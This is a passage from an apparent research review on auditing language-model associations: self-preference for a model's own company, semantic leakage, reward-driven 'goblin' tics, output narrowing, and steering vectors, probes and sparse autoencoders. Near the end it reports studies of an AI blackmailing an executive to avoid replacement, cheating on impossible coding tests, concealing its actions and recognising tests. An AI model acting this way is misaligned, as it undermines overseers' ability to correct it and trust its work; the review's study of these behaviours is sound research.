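One auditor could therefore report that GPT-4o strongly favours OpenAI, and another that it has no preference. Both would be right about the settings they used, but neither would have measured a fixed view of the companies. An audit of company preferences should state the exact system prompt and test the model under at least two identities. An empty system prompt is not neutral either, because newer models can often identify themselves. Four reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, named the right model family in 314 of 320 answers without a system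 prompt. The auditor should ask each model to identify itself under the same settings as the test.

### Is it "self-love"?

Lehr and colleagues call the pattern self-love, though they stress that it doesn't imply sentience. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o's training data included praise for Gemini, which influences its output when the prompt mentions Gemini. To rule this out, they told GPT-4o that it was Kingo, an invented model from an invented company, so it could not have learned a preference for Kingo from text about it. GPT-4o then favoured Kingo over GPT in 99.9% of words.

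Another possibility is priming, in which merely mentioning a name makes the model favour it. If so, "You are not ChatGPT" should make the model favour GPT about as much as "You are ChatGPT" does. With three wordings of the negative statement, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini for only 42%, 50% and 44% of words, compared with 94% with the positive one.

Mentioning the name was therefore not enough, but the wording mattered. "You are not Gemini Flash" raised the preference for GPT to 77% and 82% in two versions and lowered it to 38% in the third. Lehr and colleagues accept that priming may play some part.

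Role-play is harder to exclude. The researchers reasoned that a model playing a part would change its behaviour if the part were neutral, so they added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". GPT-4o's preference for itself fell only from 94% to 84%, and Gemini's stayed at 99%. This is weak evidence against role-play, because the system prompt still gave the model a character and the task still required a name for every word. GPT-4o also refused 65 times in 480 attempts, which is arguably what a neutral character would do.

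Lehr and colleagues also tested pronouns without a system prompt, so the models had no assigned role. GPT-4o favoured "I", "me" and "myself" over "they", "not me" and "other" for 99.9% of words, and Gemini did so for 78%. Ordinary language could produce this result, since people write "I love" far more often than "other love", and the researchers themselves suggest that the link may come from the training text. Comparing "she" with "other" would show how much of the preference concerns the self.

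According to the role-play reading, a model has learned that people and fictional characters favour their own side, and it applies this to whichever character it is writing. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes this view, in which the assistant is one of many characters a model can produce. In its experiments, a model's resistance to interventions and its preference for more copies of itself depended on what it had been told it was. These results support the view that identity matters, but self-love isn't needed to explain them.

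### Job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot

Lehr and colleagues also tested whether a model's assigned identity affects its decisions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a job candidate who praised one model and dismissed another. They also rated a proposal for security software and the safety of a hospital chatbot, each built on one of the models. Only the names and the assigned identity changed. The table shows GPT-4o's average ratings, from 1 to 7, when the rival was Gemini.

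| | As ChatGPT: GPT option | As ChatGPT: Gemini option | As Gemini: GPT option | As Gemini: Gemini option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | 5.17 | 4.98 | 5.05 | 5.12 |
| Security software | 5.74 | 5.62 | 5.60 | 5.88 |
| Medical chatbot | 4.77 | 4.61 | 4.57 | 5.12 |

The option that matched the assigned identity got significantly higher ratings in 20 of 24 tests across both models and all the rivals. In the one significant result in the other direction, Gemini, under its own identity, rated a chatbot built on Claude as safer than one built on Gemini.

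Most of the differences are under a quarter of a point, and ratings of 5.17 and 4.98 both mean roughly "slightly strong". Differences this small would seldom change a decision about a single candidate, but they could decide between two close ones. Lehr and colleagues calculate that the matching option would win 65.6% of comparisons between randomly drawn ratings. The candidates were identical apart from their opinions of the two models, so this is not a hiring rate. Telling the models to be neutral hardly helped here either, and the figure fell only from 66.1% to 64.9% in the six tests repeated with that instruction.

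### Company bias in the models of 2026

No one seems to have published a repeat of the pairing task on models from late 2026. Other tests have found company bias in this year's models, but the companies involved differed from test to test.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, and had other models score how favourable the answers were to the company. The analysis adjusted for some models being lenient towards every company and some stories being milder than others. On a scale from −1 to 1, models still favoured their own company by 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. There was no evidence of this bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. At each of the four companies whose models showed the bias, the newest model showed the least, though Finke and Casper note that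 it may have been better at recognising that it was being tested.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave models a question from a user considering an investment in an AI company, who wanted to know how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. They varied only the company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini was slightly more pessimistic when the company was Google. A model could have a legitimate reason to consider the company if it took the question to be about that investment. In another test, the researchers therefore only tagged the company in a tweet and asked whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic.

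The bias can also affect which evidence a model cites. Betley and colleagues asked for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make their work more meaningful in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A user who saw only one of these answers could not detect the difference.

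Labels alone can have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues had coding agents choose the best of four answers, all written by the same model but labelled as the work of different models. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26%. OpenAI's Codex treated those two labels equally on proofs but favoured GPT-4o on general questions. In an older experiment, reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, swapping the labels on news summaries reversed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5's preference for their own work.

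*Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) compared models' rankings of AI products with the products' benchmark results. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the results justified, and OpenAI's models did so most. The table compares the three companies across four of the ranking tasks.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
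|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing words with model names (Lehr and colleagues) | Strongly in favour | Strongly in favour | Strongly in favour |
| Ranking AI products (Dubash and Friedler) | In favour, most of the three | In favour | In favour |
| Discussing bad news (Finke and Casper) | Slightly in favour | Slightly in favour | No bias found |
| Forecasting the AI bubble (Betley and colleagues) | No bias found | In favour | Slightly against |

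The studies used different models, so the task may not explain all of the disagreement. Betley and colleagues also developed most of their tests on Claude, so the tests are more likely to detect Claude's biases than those of other models. Even so, a strong preference in the pairing task is not enough to conclude that a company's models will favour it everywhere.

It is also unclear whether these newer biases change with the identity a model is assigned. An auditor could tell Claude that it is Gemini and repeat the question about the AI bubble. If Claude still favoured Anthropic, the preference might be fixed, but Claude might also have rejected the new identity. *models differ in identity propensities* starts from the impression that newer models are less flexible about the identities they adopt, so the auditor would first need to check that Claude had adopted the Gemini identity.

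## Finding where an association came from

GPT-4o's preference for OpenAI over Google reversed when researchers told it that it was Gemini, so they could trace that preference to the system prompt. Most associations are harder to trace because the wording of the prompt, the persona, the training text and post-training can all produce the same output. Every association depends on training, since a prompt can only bring out what a model has learned. For practical purposes, though, the source is whichever of the four an auditor would have to change to make the association disappear.

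| Possible source | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Swap a word and sample again | The association changes with the word |
| Persona | Keep the request and change the system prompt | The association appears only with some characters |
| Training text | Test the base model and count words in its training text | The base model already makes the link, and the counts predict it |
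| Post-training | Compare the base model with later versions | The association appears or grows after the base model |

### Words that leak into the answer

*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins et al., 2024) describes semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the output. Given the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". Its story about a child named Coral was set by the sea and included crabs and dolphins.

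One test for leakage pairs each test prompt with a control. For example, the control might be "His favorite food is" and the test prompt "He likes koalas. His favorite food is". Software then uses embeddings to measure how close each answer is to the word "koalas". A pair scores 1 if the test answer is closer, 0 if the control answer is closer and 0.5 if they tie. The leak rate is the average score, which should be about 50% for a model that doesn't leak.

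All 13 models had leak rates above 50% on 109 such prompts. For GPT-4o, the automatic measures gave leak rates between 70.5% and 84.9%, and human judges gave 71.8%. Post-trained Llama models generally leaked more than their base versions. The leak rate measures how often a word shifts the answer towards it but not how far, because a slight shift counts as much as a large one.

A person's tastes might tell us something about their job, so some of this could be reasonable guesswork. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this by giving the taste to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. The paper also tested whether models could be swayed when guessing the gender of someone who had merely walked past a cosmetics store. Such prompts raised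 the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8% across all the tested places and activities that people associate with women.

An incidental word in the prompt can easily distort an audit of how a model represents power. If a prompt mentions a throne or a control room, the stories may contain more commands even though the object has nothing to do with the plot. The remedy is to replace the word with several others ("kitchen", "workshop", "waiting room"), keep the rest of the prompt the same and resample. Telling the model to ignore the word is not a reliable substitute. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) treats this kind of influence as involuntary, and studies it in models told to hide a secret while writing unrelated text.

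### What the training text predicts

If the association survives changes of wording, the model may have learned it from its training text. Testing this requires a model whose developer has published that text. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used two such models, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and measured how strongly words go together with pointwise mutual information:

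PMI(x, y) = log [P(x and y together) / (P(x) × P(y))]

The result is above zero if two words appear together more often than chance would predict. The test sentences came in pairs, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. For each pair, the researchers compared the word associations in the training text with the model's preference between the two sentences. The two were unrelated before training began. A positive relationship had appeared by step 2,000, and in OLMo it lasted through post-training. OLMo acquired most of its stereotyped preferences in the first 7% of its initial training.

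This is good evidence that such associations form early, but a correlation can't show that different text would have produced a different model. Yahia and colleagues also compared models whose training text left out one source. Without Reddit, the gender scores were closer to neutral on both benchmarks, but the race scores moved in opposite directions. Experiments that alter the training text about AI test the associations examined here more directly.

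Chance in training can also affect a model's associations. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their random training seed. Their overall bias scores differed by at most 3.94 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by 19.44. A narrow association found in a single model may therefore be partly an accident of one training run.

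When the training text is secret but the base model is available, researchers can swap the post-training data instead. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each of two base models on each of two sets of example answers. They measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models, such as choosing differently when the same odds are worded as survival or as death. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models trained on the same example answers. The base models also differed in design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training text. A model's habits in stories about power also may not follow the same pattern as its errors in reasoning.

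### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

Post-training can turn a minor habit into a strong association, and the best-documented case concerns goblins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the increase caused little alarm.

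Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations they appeared in. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with that personality as without it. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly.

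A playful system prompt partly explains playful metaphors, but not why they became more common with each release. OpenAI therefore examined the model's reinforcement learning, which trains the model using a reward that scores its answers. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

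The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblin mentions without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion during training, though the rates themselves could still be far apart. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became examples for later training, and the examples made goblins more common still. The example answers for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

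OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI resorted to instructing its coding agent, Codex, not to mention them.

OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward, so its account rests on comparisons, though these fit together well. An auditor with access only to GPT-5.5's output could have been misled, because they would have found a strong association that persisted across releases and didn't depend on a personality. The association came from a reward for playful writing, and isn't evidence of how the model represents goblins or anything else in the world. A reward for exciting stories could likewise favour plots in which a machine seizes power, without anyone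 intending it.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring pattern that has little to do with what the text needs to communicate. It recommends comparing the pattern's frequency with its frequency in other writing of the same kind. Human science fiction is full of machines that seize power, so it is a better baseline for a model's science fiction than human writing in general.

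### Does it depend on the persona?

To test whether an association belongs to a persona, an auditor can run the same requests under several system prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, did this with a goblin habit of their own making. They trained small models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then measured how far the habit spread:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

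After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others, a gap of 9.6 points. After training with a playful-mentor prompt, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit was mostly limited to that character. Across 120 trained models and four habits, the gap tended to be larger when the training prompt produced activations further from those of the default assistant.

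The playful mentor sounds much like OpenAI's Nerdy personality, but the Nerdy personality's goblin habit spread beyond it. Repeated training may explain the difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin habit first without a system prompt and then again under another character, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Reusing goblin-filled answers as general training examples could have had a similar effect at OpenAI.

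An auditor can calculate the same difference without knowing how the developer trained the model, by using the default assistant in place of the training prompt. A large difference means the association belongs mainly to the assistant. A small difference means the association is widespread, but it doesn't show that the association came from the training text, because the goblins also became widespread.

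### One answer, many times over

Post-training also makes models repeat themselves. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave a base model and its instruction-trained version eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. One of the prompts asked for a technology. On all eight, the trained model named far fewer topics than the base model and gave its most common topic much more often. Their other experiments suggest that the trained model settles on a topic before it writes the first word. Fifty answers to one prompt may therefore provide little more evidence than a single answer.

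A small preference is enough to produce this. Suppose a base model asked for a technology names AI 40% of the time, the printing press 35% and the wheel 25%. Post-training that favours typical answers can act roughly like raising each probability p to a power k and rescaling:

new share = pᵏ / (sum of pᵏ over all the answers)

With k = 20, AI's share rises from 40% to about 94%. The order of the answers stays the same, and the model has learned nothing new about AI or the printing press. An auditor who saw only the 94% might mistake it for a firm conviction that AI is the technology that matters, even though the base model favored AI only slightly.

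Human raters are one likely cause of narrowing in a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour answers that were already likely under the base model, even among equally correct ones. It also reports that training on example answers can instead make a model's answers too varied, depending on the model and the data, so an auditor has to check whether they have narrowed.

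Training can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied each group's share. On the questions the training covered, the models' answers leaned further towards the larger group than the training data did. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data.

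In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of variety through each post-training stage of Olmo 3, an open model with a reasoning version (Think) and a direct-answer version (Instruct). They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

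| Version | Example answers | Preferred and rejected answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

The Think version learned from the answers of only two other models, which probably explains its large early loss. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%, so the training data seem to matter more than post-training itself.

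In the 16 samples, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 different stories, while each final version produced about 2.6. A judge model preferred the final versions' stories more than 97% of the time, so users may well consider the narrowing an improvement. Counting distinct words would also have missed the narrowing, because the Think version's stories used more varied wording than the base model's even as their content converged.

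Narrowing also complicates comparisons between models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger post-trained models gave less varied output than smaller ones, while larger base models did not. A large model that puts AI in charge more often than a small one may therefore just be repeating its most common plot more often. The persona test has a similar weakness. G. and Lindsey found the narrowing strongest in the default assistant, so switching to a different character can weaken an association just by making the output more varied.

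The auditor can distinguish narrowing from a stronger link by making the alternatives easier to choose. In the invented example, the auditor could ask for three technologies at once, or ask the model to choose between AI and the printing press for a museum exhibit. If the model readily picks the printing press, the 94% mostly reflected narrowing.

### A checklist for one finding

Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 times for a story about the control room of a future city, and an AI system commands the city in 80 of the stories. The auditor starts with the checks that take the least effort.

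1. Change the wording. Replace "control room" with "market" or "town hall", remove "future", and sample 100 stories for each version. If AI systems now command hardly any cities, the prompt supplied the link. Suppose they still command 50%, so the wording explains only part of the finding.
2. Change the persona. Run the new prompts without a system prompt, then with several characters, such as a historian and a city planner. If the rate is 50% for the default assistant and 5% for everyone else, the association belongs mainly to the assistant.
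3. Look for narrowing. Read the stories to see whether they are one plot with different names, then ask for five different stories in a single reply. If an AI system runs the first city and mayors or councils run the other four, the 50% largely reflects a favourite plot.
4. Test the base model, if it is available. Give both versions the same opening lines to continue. A rate near 50% in the base model points to the training text, and a rate near 5% points to post-training.
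5. Search the training text, if it is public. Count how often AI systems run cities in it, and how often mayors do. Counts that match the stories make the training text a plausible source, but only training on different text could confirm it.
6. Follow the association through post-training. Test each stage the developer has released, starting with the example answers, since *Value Drifts* (2025) found that later training on preferences hardly changed the stances a model had learned from them. The developer can also take pairs of stories written for the same prompt, one with an AI system in command and one with a mayor, and check which one the reward favours. Outsiders usually can't do this for a closed model, and their report should then leave open whether the association came from the training text or from post-training.

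## Looking for the association inside the model

Suppose the control-room stories pass every check on wording, persona and narrowing, and an AI system still commands the city in half of them. To test whether the model represents AI systems as powerful, the auditor needs access to the model's activations, which requires a downloadable model or the developer's help.

### From two sets of stories to a direction

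The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Write pairs of short texts that differ only in who is in charge. In one the main character gives orders, and in the other she obeys them.
2. Run each text through the model and record its activations at one layer, either at a chosen token or averaged over the text.
3. Subtract the average for the obeying texts from the average for the commanding ones. This difference of means is the direction. Dividing it by its length gives v, which has length 1.
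4. Score a new text by projecting its activations h onto the direction: score = h · v.
5. Steer the model. While it runs, replace h with h′ = h + αv and see what changes in the output. A positive α pushes towards command and a negative one towards obedience.

Two activations per text are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Text | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding, pair 1 | 5 | 3 |
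| Commanding, pair 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Obeying, pair 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Obeying, pair 2 | 1 | −2 |

The averages are (4, 3) and (1, −1), so the difference is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The commanding texts score 4.8 on average and the obeying ones −0.2. A new text with activations (3, 2) scores 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4, so it is closer to the commanding texts. Steering it with α = 2 moves it to (4.2, 3.6) and raises its score to 5.4. An auditor can also remove the direction altogether:

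h′ = h − (h · v)v = (3, 2) − 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, −0.72)

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions for a direction that controls a behaviour: adding the direction should increase the behaviour, and removing it should suppress the behaviour.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, as it does in the embedding axes that score generated text. In an early experiment, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found that the activations for "Love" minus those for "Hate" could steer a model, while those for "Love" alone could not. But the subtraction keeps every difference between the sets, including unintended ones. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that contrasting texts often also differ in length, syntax and framing. Suppose the second activation in the example tracks only length, and the commanding texts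 happened to be longer. A long text about an obedient character, with activations (1, 5), would then score 4.6, almost as high as the average commanding text.

Even a well-made direction may steer unreliably. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven types of prompt for building directions. All seven worked on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual samples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets, including one about a model's power-seeking inclination, and found that steering worked better when the differences within pairs pointed the same way.

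An auditor can check this before steering the model. In the example, the two pairs differ by (4, 3) and (2, 5), which have cosine similarities of 0.96 and 0.97 with the overall direction. Even with this close agreement, the direction would still be mostly about length. Agreement between pairs suggests that steering will have a consistent effect, but it isn't evidence that the effect will be on power.

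### Probes and their controls

A probe's weights also define a direction, but training fits them to predict a label, such as "commands" or "obeys". In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for four concepts, including ambition and democracy. They took sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two versions of each, one with the concept and one without. In Llama 3 8B, the probes were well above 50% accurate at every layer after the initial word embeddings.

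With 4,096 weights, a probe might learn the concept from its training examples instead of finding it in the activations. Abdelwahab and colleagues therefore compressed the activations, and probes with fewer than 80 weights still did well. They also trained probes on shuffled labels and tested them on the real ones. This control can't rule out that certain words give away the label, because a probe trained on shuffled labels should fail on the real labels whether or not such words exist.

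One of their pairs shows how an unwanted cue could get in. The ambitious character, Jake, announces "I aim to reach a million followers this year", while the character without ambition is called Sarah. If the generated pairs often assigned names this way, the ambition probe would partly detect men's names. An auditor who used it to test whether the model links men with ambition would then be measuring how the dataset assigned names. One pair doesn't establish a pattern, but counting the names in the dataset would take a few minutes and show whether there is one.

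*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) proposes a more demanding control, which is to run the same probe on static embeddings, an older kind that gives each word one fixed vector. Averaging these vectors over a text discards word order, so a probe that succeeds on the averages needs only the words the text contains. On the place names that Gurnee and Tegmark used to find a map in Llama 2, averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.87 for the activations of Llama 2 7B. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries reached 0.79. Word associations can therefore account for much of the map, though not all of it.

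For power, the control would be to average the word vectors in each story and try to tell the commanding stories from the obeying ones using only those averages. If this works as well as the probe, the probe has shown only that stories about command contain words like "order" and "throne".

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and directions require the auditor to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a long list of directions, called features, from the activations alone. It is a small network that rewrites each set of activations x as a combination of a few features and then reconstructs x from them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the two halves as:

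encoder: z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

Here z lists how active each feature is, and σ sets low values to zero. W and b are learned weights and offsets. Each row of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, weighted by λ, on the number of active features:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

To steer with a feature, the auditor sets its entry in z to a chosen value, decodes the result, and adds back the original reconstruction error so that nothing else changes. The features start without names, so researchers usually label each one by reading the texts in which it is most active, or have a language model do so.

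In 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported features related to power-seeking among the millions extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet. These features show that the model can recognise the subject, not that it seeks power.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) then tested whether such labels predict what steering does. It covered 29 features of the same model, mostly related to social bias and political ideology. Steering factors between −5 and 5 left the model's general knowledge largely intact, while stronger ones damaged it. Within that range, turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for the feature specifically about immigration. Testing only the intended outcome would have missed the larger effect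 in both cases.

Researchers still disagree about how well these features steer a model. On AxBench, an earlier benchmark, simple methods did better. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results by labelling features with the tags that users attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but steering still did not match telling the model what to write about.

### Five traits and one axis of agency

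In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for five agent traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. Yap wrote 1,520 pairs of prompts meant to bring out more or less of each trait, trained a probe on the autoencoder features, and passed the probe's weights through the decoder to get a steering vector.

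The model then worked on 50 tasks under 36 conditions, one of them without steering. It could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user questions. Without steering, it averaged 1.04 questions and 0.30 other tool calls per task. With the autonomy vector at a multiplier of 2, it averaged 0.12 questions and 2.10 other calls. Other calls rose by 1.01 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.60 to 1.43. At a multiplier of 5, the model used no tools.

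Yap expected five separate effects, but every vector made the model ask the user less often. The table gives the effects in standard deviations at a multiplier of 2.

| Vector added | Its own measure | Tasks with no question to the user | Other tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk calibration | 0.40 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
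| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Yap concludes that the model has one dominant axis of agency, running from asking to acting. But a task counts as autonomous whenever the model asks no questions, even if it does nothing. Yap reports that the persistence and risk vectors mainly suppressed questions without getting the model to do anything else, so their results, the two largest in the table, are poor evidence of agency.

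The deference vector is also odd, because adding it made the model less deferential. This may be because Yap's definition of deference includes following instructions literally, but a vector that reduces the trait it is named after still fails the first condition for a direction. All 35 steered conditions used one of the five vectors, so there is no random vector of the same size to compare them with. Some of the shared effect might come from disturbing a model whose strongest tendency is to ask.

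The axis is also a pattern in behaviour, not a single direction in the activations. The five vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the highest cosine similarity between any two is 0.086, though most come from different layers, which makes them hard to compare.

Yap also found that a probe can predict a trait accurately without its direction being able to steer the model. The probes for risk calibration and tool use came from the same layer and predicted their traits about equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), but only the tool-use vector got the model to do more. Steering had a detectable effect when applied while the model read the prompt, but not when applied only while it wrote. An auditor who steered only the output would therefore have wrongly concluded that the autonomy vector did nothing. Yap tested a single model with an unusual architecture, so the effect of timing may differ in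 others.

### Desperation, calm and blackmail

In the fullest study of concept directions in an agent, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic examined emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then averaged its activations for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. From each emotion's average they subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. The same step would help a study of power deal with confounds such as length.

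To check that the vectors respond to meaning as well as vocabulary, the researchers varied only one number in a prompt, such as the dose of a painkiller the user had taken. The vectors' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

One behavioural test concerns power over others. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a company, who learns from emails that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with a strength of 0.05, meaning 5% of the typical size of the activations at that layer.

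| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

They also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. As they increased the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, the share of runs in which the model cheated rose from about 5% to about 70%. When they did the same with the "calm" vector, the share fell from about 65% to about 10%.

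These effects are large for such small amounts of steering, and they differ between vectors, so they are not just the result of disturbing the model. But the blackmail rates come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Tracking only blackmail can also make a harmful change look like an improvement. Blackmail peaked at a low strength of the "angry" vector and then declined, partly because the more strongly steered model exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

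Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and stress that they don't imply that the model has feelings. Critics question whether the vectors represent emotions. Barenholtz took 709 stories that another researcher had generated with the same instructions, which forbid naming the emotion. Averaged word vectors distinguished each of 12 emotions from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, which is the chance that a story about the emotion scores higher than a story about another one. Guessing would give 0.5. Vocabulary can therefore explain much of the success in recognising emotions in stories. It can't explain the effects of steering, as Barenholtz acknowledges, and averaged word vectors can't test the painkiller result.

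Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, accepts that steering works but suggests that the vectors represent situations rather than emotions. Desperate people in stories are usually also running out of options, so the "desperate" vector may encode having few options left rather than desperation. Peiris notes that steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat without sounding desperate. This is weak evidence, since a cause of behaviour needn't show in the wording. Peiris also writes that this steering changed the tone of the output but not what the model did, which is the reverse of the published result.

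A stronger, more general objection is that averaging stories cannot separate an emotion from the situation that usually comes with it. Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, concealed what it had done. Anthropic's published analysis of those episodes used features from sparse autoencoders. If the concealment features are active and the emotion vectors are not, monitoring emotions would miss that kind of misconduct. A more direct test would build the vector from stories in which desperate people have plenty of options and calm people have none. Texts about power need the same treatment, because characters who command others are usually also confident, rich and busy.

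### What a feature's label can miss

A similar objection applies to feature labels, because researchers choose them from the texts that activate a feature, not from what the feature does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined a feature of Qwen3 1.7B that is most active when the model writes that it is an AI without thoughts or emotions. They used the feature to steer the model at five strengths and collected 96 answers at each strength to questions such as "Are you sentient?"

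| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the feature often made the model write like a philosopher deep in contemplation. If the label described what the feature causes, turning it up should have kept the disclaimers instead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that a label may describe when a feature is active rather than what it causes.

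Their evidence is suggestive but limited. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition. A push of 500 is about a third of the typical size of this model's activations while it reads a prompt, far more than the 5% in the blackmail test. They found a cleaner case in Gemma 2 2B, where turning down a similar feature reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and made the model refer to itself as "we" in every answer, while the text stayed fluent. But the drop in disclaimers follows from the feature's label, so the label was incomplete rather than wrong. A search of 50 features in the Qwen model found no other coherent case.

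The controls are useful regardless of the conclusion. Pushing against three features at once filled recipes and instructions with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 outputs. Random directions that distorted the activations by about the same amount did so in only 6 of 2,400. The random pushes also made the wording less varied, so a random direction is a fair comparison but can still damage the text. Standard checks for broken text, which look for loops and very short answers, passed outputs with only about a third of the normal variety in vocabulary. An auditor who steers with a "power" feature should therefore try several strengths in both directions, compare the results with random pushes and read the outputs.

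### Is there a direction for social power?

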